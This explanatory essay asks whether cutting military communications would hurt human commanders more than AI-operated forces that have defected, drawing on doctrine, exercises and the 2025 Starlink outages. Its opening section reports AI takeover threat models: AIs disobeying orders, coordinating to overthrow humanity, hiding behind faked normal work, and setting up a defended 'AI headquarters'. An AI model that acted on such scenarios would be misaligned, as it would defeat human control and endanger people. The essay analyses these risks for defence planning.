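# Whether a communications blackout hurts human commanders more than defected AI-operated forces

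## What is being compared when communications are cut?

A communications blackout is the loss, deliberate or not, of most of the internet, satellite, cable and radio links between military units and their headquarters. Armies usually think of a blackout as something inflicted by an enemy or bad luck, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have considered imposing one on purpose. If AI systems that run weapons and military support functions stopped obeying people and acted against them, cutting the links might keep those systems from working together. Human armies also use links, often the same ones, to find targets, pass orders and request ammunition, so a blackout would hurt both sides. The question is which side would lose more of its ability to fight.

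No conflict between human commanders and defected AI-operated forces has happened, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from scenarios, tabletop exercises, military doctrine, and jamming and outages in ordinary wars.

### A military that stops obeying

Suppose a country's armed forces already use AI to operate drones, some ground vehicles and air defences, to sort intelligence, and to route fuel and spare parts. Some of these systems then stop following their human chain of command and begin to act against it. These are the defected AI-operated forces. The human commanders keep their soldiers, their crewed vehicles and aircraft, and any equipment that no AI controls. They may also have to switch off AI tools that still seem loyal, because nobody can be sure that they are. Someone in the command post proposes cutting the network.

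The ignored order at the centre of this story appears in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on how control over AI might fail. Military leaders issue an order, nothing happens, and their emergency response runs into the same problem. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, described a larger version in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his version, rival states that distrust one another rush to build largely automated militaries, and the takeover may consist only of those militaries not carrying out an order.

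The nearest thing to a rehearsal is a set of four two-hour exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. The fifty players, about a third of them current or former officials, took the parts of the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and had begun taking over factories. In every run the players wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but they doubted that the government could do it. They also thought that isolating compromised data centres made sense whoever the attacker turned out to be. The exercises show which responses informed people would favour, but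 they did not measure how cutting communications would affect either side's ability to fight.

Disrupting coordination is an attractive aim because a prominent argument that AI could win such a conflict depends heavily on it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) sets aside AI far cleverer than people and considers what a great many AIs of roughly human ability could do. If training such a system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, then the same amount of computing used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years. It could equally run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included. The copies could then increase their numbers by earning money, renting more hardware and finding ways to run more cheaply.

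Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but argues that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safely. They might get it through human allies, or by faking normal work on a company's machines. If they already operated military drones, they could defend the property by force. Once the AIs there were ready to attack, AIs elsewhere would coordinate with them.

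Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and a footnote on the mechanism offers little more than the suggestion that AIs could email one another. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that much of the plan seems to need a central body that keeps an up-to-date picture of the world and turns it into joint action. If that is right, a blackout could disrupt much of the plan. Copies inside a single data centre would still exchange messages over the building's own wiring, but their links to machines in the field are more exposed. Those links matter because Karnofsky counts operating robots and military equipment remotely among the ways an AI without a body could do harm.

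### What the links carry

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment a commander relies on to learn what is happening and direct forces. The US military definition, reproduced in NIST's *Command and Control* glossary entry, lists communications as one of five components, alongside personnel, equipment, facilities and procedures. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as a form of communication that conveys decisions and intent. Under these definitions, a blackout takes away much of a commander's control but not the authority to command.

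The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* treats control as feedback, the information that flows back to the commander about how the situation differs from the plan. A general who loses contact therefore loses that information as well as the ability to send orders. The manual, which dates from 1996 and which the Marine Corps still lists as current, also places part of command and control before the battle, in drills, training and the commander's intent (a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end). None of these needs a working radio during the battle. Instructions loaded into a machine before the links fail do a similar job for the AI side.

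"Blackout" can refer to several different losses, and they do not fall on the same functions.

| What fails | What forces use it for | Who could cause the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Email, cloud software, civilian suppliers, access to AI models in distant data centres | Governments and network operators, intruders (including the AI side), accidents |
| Satellite links | Long-range voice and data, control of drones beyond the horizon | Satellite owners, jammers, intruders in ground stations |
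| Tactical radio | Orders, requests for fire, position reports and drone control at short range | Anyone with a jammer close enough, or a commander who orders radio silence |
| Satellite navigation | Position and precise time | The states that run the satellites, jammers, senders of false signals |

Satellite navigation differs from the other links because a receiver only listens. Losing it doesn't directly stop anyone from communicating, but guided weapons may miss and equipment that takes its time from the satellites may lose synchronization. Proposals for stopping a rogue AI usually focus on the public internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND writes that military functions now depend on the internet, but expects satellite connections and private networks to survive even the loss of the undersea cables. An internet shutdown,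 if anyone could achieve one, might therefore leave much military traffic running on both sides. Military texts call such partial conditions degraded communications, meaning links that are denied, disrupted, intermittent or low in capacity.

People might also find themselves in a blackout they did not choose. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs could infiltrate computer systems until they were able to disable or control most other people's equipment. In one of the RAND exercises, players reasoned that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications already, and that any response would need separate, trusted channels. A network on which the enemy can read messages or forge orders is worth less to people than a secure one, and may even be worse than no network at all. The AI side would gain by leaving the links up for as long as they served it better than they served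 people, and by cutting them once that changed.

### Two opposing claims

The argument that people would lose more from a blackout starts with how a modern army divides its work. The person who sees a target, the person who decides to attack it and the person who fires are often in three different places, and the truck bringing more shells is in a fourth. Communications links connect them. The Marine Corps writes that without command and control, "military units degenerate into mobs".

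The Marine Corps manual opens with an invented battle that shows how ordinary this dependence is. A lieutenant tells his company commander that somebody, possibly a neighbouring company, is moving through the woods on the flank. The neighbours don't appear on the commander's electronic map of friendly transmitters, either because they are badly lost or because someone has keyed in the wrong code. The lieutenant cannot raise them by radio, so a sergeant has to run across and look. In a blackout every company would have that problem at once, and the sergeant could not radio back the answer.

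A drone with on-board autonomy can navigate and choose or attack targets using only the computer it carries. Its sensors, decision-making and weapon are all in one airframe, so a blackout cannot cut them off from each other. It does not panic when it loses contact with headquarters. A thousand drones may also run the same program, so each can predict the others' behaviour more easily than a soldier can predict a stranger's. The Marine Corps acknowledges that some control, such as guiding a missile in flight, must be so fast and precise that only computers can do it.

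The case that the AI side would lose more starts from the fact that people, too, can make decisions without outside contact, and can do so across a very wide range of problems. A platoon out of contact can still assess the terrain, question a prisoner, repair a truck and make a fair guess at what its commander would want. Armies prepare for this through mission command, in which commanders explain the purpose and the result they want, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Creating Effective Command and Control*, a later chapter of the same U.S. Marine Corps manual, treats disruption as a normal course of events that command and control should withstand.

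The invented battle also supports this side. When the neighbouring company arrives, its commander takes over the lieutenant's platoon without asking anyone, because the platoon is in that company's fight, and the platoon's own commander lets this stand. A division commander and a few Marines making coffee work out what the enemy is doing more clearly than software that rated its best single estimate 45 per cent reliable. The story was written for teaching, so it shows what the Corps hopes its people will do but not how often they do it.

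The most capable AI does not fit inside a small drone. Vox, in an article on Vermeer's work, pointed out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. A weapon that relies on a remote model loses access to it when the communications link is cut, and many weapons can decide little on their own. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, described current drones as largely remote-controlled. An AI that took over such a drone from its human pilot would depend on the signal as the pilot did. Scharre also expects competition for speed to push militaries towards handing control to the machines themselves, which would reduce that dependence.

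Much of the disagreement depends on where decisions are made when communications are cut, and the AI side may be able to influence this. The AIs in Shulman's account wait for an opportunity to act together. A force that can choose when to act could also wait until enough of its software was installed in the vehicles.

### The relative-loss test

To compare the two sides, let *H* stand for the fighting power of the human side and *A* for that of the AI side, with 0 marking the time before the blackout and 1 the time after it. The blackout favours humans only if

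*H*₁ / *H*₀ > *A*₁ / *A*₀

that is, only if humans keep a larger share of their power than the AI side keeps of its own. So long as both sides have some power left, this is the same as asking whether *H*₁ / *A*₁ is greater than *H*₀ / *A*₀, or in plain words whether humans are stronger relative to their opponent than they were. The Marine Corps takes the same view of command and control in general when it writes that its effectiveness can be measured "only in relation to the enemy".

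Suppose humans start with 100 units of power and the AI side with 80, and a blackout cuts humans to 40. If the AI side also falls to 40, humans have kept 40 per cent of their power and the AI side 50 per cent, so the humans' five-to-four lead becomes a tie. If the AI side falls to 20 instead, it has kept only 25 per cent, and humans lead by two to one. Both sides lose 60 units in that second case, but the humans' lead still grows, which is why the test compares the share each side keeps and not the amount it loses. The break-even point is 32 units for the AI side, or 40 per cent of 80, which leaves the ratio at five to four.

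These numbers are invented, and fighting power is not a single quantity, but the test still helps avoid mistakes in the comparison. *H*₀ has to be the humans' fighting power on the day they decide, after the defection and with the network in whatever state the enemy has left it. An army that uses its strength from the week before will overstate how much a blackout weakens it. The result also depends on when the second measurement is taken, since an hour of silence and a month of it have different effects. A side can also pass the test and still be losing, as when humans go from 50 against 100 to 20 against 30, which improves their position but leaves them the weaker side.

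Vermeer sets a similar condition for a harsher measure, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon detonated in space. It could damage computers and power grids as well as communications. Vermeer lists four assumptions that would have to hold before the United States could sensibly use one against a rogue AI. The third is that the attack would do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive. An AI with shielded robots or backed-up systems might survive the pulse, while people would have crippled the computing, telecommunications and power they needed to fight it.

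Vermeer uses a looser standard for an internet shutdown, weighing the disruption to the AI against the harm to human infrastructure and the global economy. The relative-loss test applies the stricter comparison to communications and counts only losses of fighting power. It leaves out payments, hospitals and food supply, which any government would also have to weigh.

A blackout can also improve the ratio of human to AI power but leave humans too weak for a decisive act that requires a minimum of strength. One example is seizing a data centre that runs the AI side's remote models. Troops have to reach it with fuel and ammunition, overcome its defences, and bring engineers who know what to disconnect. Suppose this takes 50 units of human power. If the blackout cuts human power from 100 units to 40, humans can no longer attempt the seizure, even if they outweigh the AI side by two to one. For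 such a plan, the test needs a second condition, that *H*₁ is at least the minimum the act requires.

The AI side may also have a minimum. If it needs 45 units to hold the power stations that keep its servers running, a fall to 40 could ruin it, even though the ratio shifted in its favor.

Data centres are the natural example because such an enemy is most exposed at its servers. Karnofsky expects that people who recognised the threat could attack the few areas that hold most of the servers, and Shulman notes that servers remain open to physical destruction until the AIs have something sturdier that does not depend on people. A blackout would not destroy the servers. In Vermeer's analysis, an internet shutdown could at best contain a rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

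## How much do human commanders depend on communications links?

How much fighting power human forces would lose in a blackout depends on how many of their ordinary actions need a communications link and how well they manage without one. An artillery strike is a good example because it divides one task among people who may never meet.

### One strike from start to finish

Suppose an infantry battalion's small drone finds an enemy rocket launcher some way behind the front and sends video to its crew by radio. If jamming breaks that link, the crew sees nothing and the drone follows whatever instructions the crew programmed beforehand. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, a 2025 paper by the British and American defence researchers Chan, Santry and Hawkins, gives the example of a drone that flies behind a mountain and needs its path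 and tasks set in advance for the time until it reappears. The crew can watch the recording after the drone lands, or an observer with binoculars can search for the launcher if a hill has a view of it.

Next the crew reports to headquarters. Ukrainian units use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to operate drones, coordinate artillery and keep track of the battle, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* (2025). With a connection like that, officers far from the front can watch what the crew watches. Without it, the crew can read out a grid reference and a description over voice radio, or send a line of text, and the officers have to decide how far to trust the report without seeing the picture.

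Staff at headquarters must now work out whether the launcher belongs to the enemy. They compare the report with other sensors and with a digital map of friendly positions, which stays accurate only while friendly units keep reporting. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a platoon leader has to send the platoon's position every minute from an area with patchy coverage. When reports fail, the commander has outdated or wrong information about where the platoon is. The platoon can try another radio or pass its reports through a unit with better contact. Software can also estimate a silent platoon's current position from its last known one. If all of that fails, staff can call the neighbouring units one by one and ask.

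Someone with the necessary authority then orders the attack, by voice or over the same digital system. If the order cannot get through, the gun battery either waits or acts on permission it received earlier. Commanders have to give this permission before they lose contact.

An artillery battery receives the target's coordinates as data, and a computer works out where to point the guns. If the data link is down, someone reads the numbers aloud over a radio or field telephone and a gunner types them in, which risks a wrong digit. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), a trade-press article, lists artillery fire control among the functions that suffer when an enemy interferes with satellite navigation. Crews can survey the guns' position by older methods and fire more shells to make up for lost accuracy.

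The drone stays overhead while the shells land so that its crew can correct the aim and see whether the launcher burns. If the pictures stop, the battery has to decide whether to fire again without knowing if the launcher still works. A second drone or a patrol can check, but the launcher may have driven off by then.

Finally, the battery needs more shells. Logistics software normally passes the request to a depot. A driver can carry a written list instead, or the depot can send a fixed load every day whether or not the guns have fired. Forces can also store ammunition near the guns in advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after a series of 12,000-person exercises in summer 2025, US Air Force leaders concluded that supplies have to be in position before the fighting begins.

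Every step has a substitute, but nearly all the substitutes are slower, and the delays add up. If a digital handoff takes ten seconds and a spoken one takes two minutes, four handoffs before the first shell is fired would take 40 seconds digitally or eight minutes by voice. If the launcher drives away five minutes after the drone spots it, the army relying on voice would miss it, even though every message got through.

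A chain of links is less reliable than any one of its links. If five links each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five work only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time. Giving each link an equally good and independent backup raises the figure to 0.99⁵ ≈ 95 per cent. But a backup that uses the same satellites as the main link may not help when those satellites fail.

Against some targets, voice calls to neighbouring units are too slow to replace data links. According to Military Embedded Systems, the time between detecting a low-flying cruise missile and intercepting it may be 60 to 90 seconds. In that time, radar data has to reach a command post, people or software have to identify the missile and calculate how to hit it, and an order has to reach the right launcher.

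### Why armies accepted the dependence

Plenty of fighting doesn't need such a chain. For example, a tank crew that sees an enemy tank can shoot at it. Armies built long chains because a gun is far more useful when it can fire at anything any friendly sensor has found, rather than only at what its own crew can see.

The largest American effort to extend this principle is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, a plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the army, navy, air force and other services. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019. CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many separate purchases rather than a single program or machine. According to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reports to the US Congress, the military still relies largely on operations centres where information arrives on several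 displays and analysts type it into another system. The auditors call this the "swivel chair" approach.

Removing the retyping can help a great deal. U.S. Central Command told GAO that data-sharing tools from one experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. In another case, software that linked operational plans to supply data let planners immediately see where a plan might run short and change it. The tenfold figure comes from the command itself and measures targets handled rather than battles won, but it gives an idea of how much output the command could lose if it had to go back to the old method.

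Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) describes the same gain between services. An Army radar operator who sees incoming missiles may now spend minutes passing the warning by radio and other channels to ships and fighters that could help. A shared network could do this in seconds. The older *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network* covers a much smaller scale. Soldiers played the part of two reconnaissance platoons with networked sensors and radios, and the results suggested that the equipment helped them at the tactical level.

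The US Army's current version is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which about 10,000 soldiers tried out in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division used it, said a shared picture of friendly and enemy positions let the division fire and move faster, as reported in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Soldiers gave a more mixed account in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). They liked the live location tracking, but connections failed fairly often and hardware overheated, and some soldiers got antennas working again by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

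The features that make NGC2 attractive also make its loss damaging. According to DVIDS's *Army leaders* (2026), a US military press release, it replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data. That lets an artillery officer see supply problems, but one failure can affect several functions at once. Good links also allow units to fight as one force while spread out, which makes them harder to find and hit. After Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado in May 2026, Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, described the right spacing as "uncomfortably dispersed" in Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). If the links fail, dispersed units are still hard to hit, but a commander who might once have walked to the next command post faces a long drive.

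In *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, an essay written for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, before the strategy became public, Clark and Patt think it unlikely that US forces could reliably connect every sensor, weapon and commander against a capable opponent such as China. They accept that such a network could work well in a benign environment. They propose letting command arrangements follow whatever links survive. Software would show field commanders which forces they could still reach despite jamming, including forces with different radios, and those commanders would take charge of them. Headquarters would catch up when contact returned.

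Official opinion has since moved somewhat towards theirs. A senior Air Force official told GAO that most people involved now consider the original slogan of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" unrealistic and unhelpful. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an airpower think tank, calls the Air Force's existing command architecture "brittle" against strong opponents, though it served well in the wars after the Cold War. Breaking Defense (2026), reporting on the Air Force's new communications directorate, interprets Chinese doctrine as putting US communication lines first on the target list.

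One way to reduce dependence on communications links is to shorten the chain between sensors and weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports on a Mitchell Institute wargame in which one team relied heavily on shorter-range aircraft and long-range chains of sensors and weapons. An opponent could disrupt those chains more easily than the chains of another team, which used stealth bombers and new fighters to find and attack targets with less outside help. The magazine also described a related concept in which small formations of advanced aircraft stop communicating with the wider network but stay in touch with each other over short-range, low-power links. Both ideas make crewed aircraft work more like drones with on-board autonomy. A blackout would hurt such a formation less than it would hurt a brigade whose guns, observers and commanders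 are miles apart.

CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, suggests an aim close to the relative-loss test. US forces should seek "degradation dominance", which means working well enough with damaged systems while imposing proportional damage on Chinese and Russian ones. All of these sources assume that the opponent is another state. Defected AI-operated forces might be a harder opponent in one respect, since some of them would have been legitimate users of the network until they defected.

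### The Starlink outages of 2025

On 24 July 2025, a failure in Starlink's internal software took the service down worldwide. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that it was down "across the entire front", and later wrote that it had returned by about 1:05 a.m. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports these details and adds that Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025.

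Fighting did not stop. Brovdi wrote that crews had flown combat missions without a video feed and had used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander told Reuters anonymously that their unit had to postpone several combat operations. Brovdi did not say which video was missing. Many small drones send pictures straight to their pilots by radio, so the main loss was probably the onward stream to headquarters and other units. If so, the people coordinating the pilots often could not see what the pilots saw.

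Brovdi concluded that Ukraine should diversify its communications, as Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025) also reports. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, went further. He told Reuters that if the internet connection is lost, "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone", and he wanted local networks that work without the internet. That night's events do not fully support his claim, because crews kept flying. His description better fits the centralised part of the work, which OCHI supports.

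Starlink failed again on 15 September. Brovdi reported the loss at 7:28 a.m. and a gradual return at 8:02, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink satellite network gradually resumes operation* (2025). Euromaidan Press reported only partial stability at 10:00 and wrote that the outage had seriously complicated operations at the front, but named no mission that stopped. Even a short loss matters because Starlink keeps targeting posts and small units connected after the enemy has cut fibre and jammed mobile phone towers, according to Army Recognition's *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company* (2025). In those places Starlink is already the backup, and the next backup may be a voice radio.

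These outages show that a modern army at war loses capability within minutes when one important link fails, but they are poor evidence about a blackout. Both were accidents, so no enemy had an attack timed to coincide with them. Both were short enough that a commander could reasonably postpone an operation and wait, which is a much worse choice when nobody knows whether the link will return this month. Radios and other links also kept working. The reports don't include figures for targets missed, ground lost or casualties, so they provide no percentage for the relative-loss test.

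It is unclear which army the July Starlink outage hurt more. Ukrainian officials say that Russian troops were also using Starlink widely at the front, so the outage may have weakened both sides. The effect was more one-sided in February 2026, when SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine. The Polish research centre OSW (2026) reports that Russian units then had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days.

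### What exercises and experiments have found

In an exercise, planners can choose which links fail and when. Exercise results also help to separate three harms that reports from the front tend not to distinguish. A headquarters may not know what is happening, it may be unable to direct its units, and units may be unable to coordinate with each other. Each can occur without the others. A general with a working voice radio but no position reports can still give orders, but may order a battalion to cross a bridge that it crossed an hour ago.

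At the National Training Center in California, a full-time opposing force fights visiting US Army brigades with simulated bullets and real jamming. Its officers told Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) that they can't completely shut down a brigade's communications. Army units plan for four layers of links (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), and usually one of them works. The usual complaint is that visiting units lose the digital map that shows friendly and enemy forces in nearly real time. They have to rebuild that picture from crackling voice calls or text chat, and commanders struggle to keep up with the battle. Captain Jake Thomas of the opposing force sees "an over-reliance on technology" in many of these units.

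In the Ivy Mass exercise, the Army tested how a whole division coped with disrupted communications. It used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams, and planners used real interference where they could instead of telling units to pretend they had lost contact. Domestic rules forbid jamming satellite navigation, so other devices imitated the effect. Brasher's opposing force found that partial jamming often worked better than a complete cut. Soldiers who recognised an attack switched on sensing equipment and dealt with it. When the network merely ran badly, they suspected their own equipment and focused on repairs.

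That finding matters to anyone considering a blackout, because people who cut the links themselves would know the cause and the time and could switch to their backups immediately. An AI side with access to the network might prefer to leave it half working, with missing messages and plausible faults. That would lower *H*₀, the humans' starting power, before anyone cut a link.

The Army also put small devices into vehicle cables at Ivy Mass to imitate the loss of satellite and mobile phone links without transmitting anything. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) quotes a team leader who said that reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. The reports show that soldiers met a lot of interference and often found a way round it, but they don't measure how much slower or weaker the division became.

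Most of the evidence on direction concerns delay. Captain Jonathan Maher, formerly of the opposing force in California, said that messages between higher and lower levels take longer over backup links, and that the slower reaction gives the opposing force a tactical advantage. That force also uses AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices and issue false orders. A unit that has learned to doubt its commander's voice must check each order before obeying it, which takes longer over a bad link.

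Some of this dependence comes from training more than equipment. The opposing force has the same digital maps as the visiting brigades, but its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, said that it sends information over all four communications layers all the time and doesn't slow down when one fails. Junior leaders decide for themselves when to switch layers. The opposing force also fights eight to ten of these battles a year, which most brigades could not do.

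Better software may also reduce commanders' dependence on communications links. According to Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*, a summary of press coverage, the Army's NGC2 system rerouted traffic so well under jamming that the Army had to disable some features to stress it. But a blackout removes most of the routes that rerouting depends on.

An experiment with AI agents gives weak evidence about which command structures suffer most when messages are lost. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) compared simulated teams defending a perimeter, including one under a central commander and one that decided by consensus. When many messages in a row were lost, the rate at which intruders got through rose by 10 percentage points for the commander's team and did not change for the consensus team. But the 95 per cent interval for the commander's team ran from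 −6 to +26, so chance could explain the rise. Scattered losses at the same average rate changed each team's result by at most 2 points. Long silences may therefore matter more to these agents than the total number of lost messages, though people may cope differently.

The inability to combine actions is probably the most dangerous of the three harms. Captain Ethan Christensen, who also served in the opposing force, described success as getting visiting units to commit their forces "in a piecemeal fashion". A simple model of attrition that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows why this works. The model assumes that every fighter can shoot at any enemy, so a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 30 attackers meet 25 equally good defenders all at once, the attackers win with √(30² − 25²), or about 17, survivors. If the same 30 arrive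 with the same weapons but in three separate groups of ten, the defenders beat each group in turn and have √(25² − 3 × 10²), or about 18, survivors. Real battles are much messier, but the example shows how a blackout could make a winning force lose even though the blackout itself destroys nothing.

Units that cannot coordinate may also attack each other. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, a fast advance and scattered fighting disrupted communication between Marine units and their air support, and an American A-10 attack aircraft hit a Marine unit, causing casualties. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings.

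Few experiments have measured how much coordination people lose when communications are disrupted. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes a laboratory task in which about two dozen people worked with two robots to scan codes, some with full communications and some with interruptions. The interrupted group took an average of 8 minutes 28 seconds, about 35 per cent longer than the other group's 6 minutes 15 seconds. They also scanned more codes alone, 6.4 each instead of 5.3. The slower work and reduced sharing resembled what the officers in California describe, but the 35 per cent figure can't be applied to a brigade because the participants were not under fire and their partners were robots.

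Better figures may take a while, because the Army is still developing its ability to simulate complex degraded communications, as Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Chan and colleagues see a great need for experiments that trace the effects from the radio to the mission, and they propose starting with a strike much like the one on the rocket launcher. A platoon commander would find a target and request artillery fire over a fully working network. Researchers would then introduce each kind of degradation in turn, measure its effect on the request, and repeat the test with backups in place. Later rounds would add other services and allied countries, whose networks and rules may be incompatible even when every link is working.

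## How well can human forces fight without contact with their commanders?

For most of history, armies routinely fought out of contact with their commanders because messages travelled no faster than a horse. According to the U.S. Army's main manual on mission command, *Mission Command* (2019), this modern method of doing it well grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers spent the following decades working out how to direct large armies over wide battlefields. They came to believe that the officer on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would deal with threats and openings faster if he had the authority to decide. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, didn't expect any plan to hold for long after the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he wanted orders to contain the objective and little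 else. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888.

The American version has more mixed origins. According to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), some Civil War leaders combined Prussian ideas with American tactics, and generals after the Second World War studied how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front. In 1905 the US Army was already advising officers to leave detail out of any order that would take a long time to arrive, since the situation might change on the way. In a communications blackout, officers would again have to work from orders that might be out of date.

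### What has to happen before the links fail

The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Much of this work is done in advance. Commanders write their intent personally, in no more than a short paragraph, and explain it face to face if they can. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. A company commander who knows what the brigade commander wants can then act sensibly even if the battalion headquarters between them is lost.

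The Army's model for mission orders dates from the Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the plan of campaign to him. Sherman wrote back six days later with a plan and said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against another Union general. Grant could see from the letter that Sherman had understood him.

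The U.S. Army treats disciplined initiative as a duty, and this matters most in a blackout. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. If they then can't reach their commander, they must depart from their orders and report what they did when they can. Before acting, they should ask whether the action serves the higher commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

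The US Space Force lists the same seven principles in *Space Doctrine Publication 6-0, Mission Command* (2024), but is franker about how hard they are to apply. A 2018 revision of the Marine Corps manual changed only gendered wording. The Army's 2019 edition, which appears still to be in force, replaced a 2012 edition that had confused people by using "mission command" as the name for command and control in general. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026) introduces a doctrine note, added by the Army in May 2026, on splitting a large headquarters into small, scattered ones.

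### A battalion loses contact

Suppose a battalion has orders to hold a road junction until noon, to keep enemy tanks away from a bridge while the rest of the brigade crosses. The brigade commander has also told the battalion to stay south of a railway line, because a neighbouring brigade will shell anything that moves north of it, and not to fire artillery into a village beside the junction.

At 5:00 a.m. every link to brigade headquarters fails. At 5:40 scouts find a column of tanks to the south, on a forest track that the planners had thought impassable. The tanks are bypassing the junction and have 10 kilometres to go to the bridge, which they will reach in 40 minutes at 15 kilometres an hour. A motorcyclist averaging 30 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes each way to cover the 12 kilometres to brigade headquarters, and the staff need perhaps ten minutes to decide. An answer would therefore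 take 58 minutes and arrive 18 minutes after the tanks reached the bridge.

The decision is fairly easy because the officer knows the purpose of the order. With only the order to go on, the officer would stay at the junction. Instead, the officer sends two companies to block the track and keeps a third at the junction, because neighbouring units are counting on somebody being there. One motorcyclist takes a note explaining the change to brigade headquarters, and another takes one to the nearest battalion.

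Two small changes would make the example much harder. If the tanks had come north of the railway, the battalion could have reached them only by entering the area that friendly guns were shelling. The commander would have had to decide whether the bridge was worth the risk of losing a company to the neighbours' fire, without being able to ask them to stop. If brigade headquarters had instead moved the crossing to another bridge at 5:15, the battalion would have fought well for a bridge that no longer mattered. The Army warns that shared understanding is perishable, and in a blackout each unit's understanding starts to go out of date immediately.

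A fictional battle in a Marine Corps manual includes a similar episode. A helicopter pilot spots an enemy armoured column on ground thought to be impassable. Bad weather has been interfering with the radio all day, so the pilot lands beside the nearest friendly vehicle and finds Captain Takashima, an old classmate. Within minutes, Takashima decides that the whole battalion should turn 90 degrees left. The objectives on the map have changed, but the aim is still to find the main enemy force and destroy it. He then tells his radio operator to contact the battalion commander. In a blackout, Takashima could have turned his own company, but he probably couldn't have got the other companies to turn in time.

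### Runners, wire and standing instructions

A force without perfect contact may still have several slower ways to send a message. Armies rank these in the four-layer plans mentioned earlier, called PACE plans after the layers' initials. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends the same method to civilian emergency services. *Picking up the PACE* (2026), in Breaking Defense, describes a typical Army plan that starts with secure FM radio, then moves to satellite calls, long-range high-frequency radio, and finally an infrared strobe light or a runner.

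A good plan also sets out when to switch methods and how to recognise a genuine message. A detailed example is the *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)* (2025), which the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, made to accompany a short story. Units check in every 15 minutes and change to the second method after two missed checks, or after ten minutes in which more than half the data is lost. If satellite contact then fails for 45 minutes, they move to the third. In an emergency, couriers carry one-line orders on paper. The recipient looks for a unit stamp or an ink signature and asks for a spoken password, and the courier records everyone who handles the paper. Flares can open a lane for medical helicopters. Anyone still uncertain should carry out the commander's intent within set limits, and must identify a target positively before firing.

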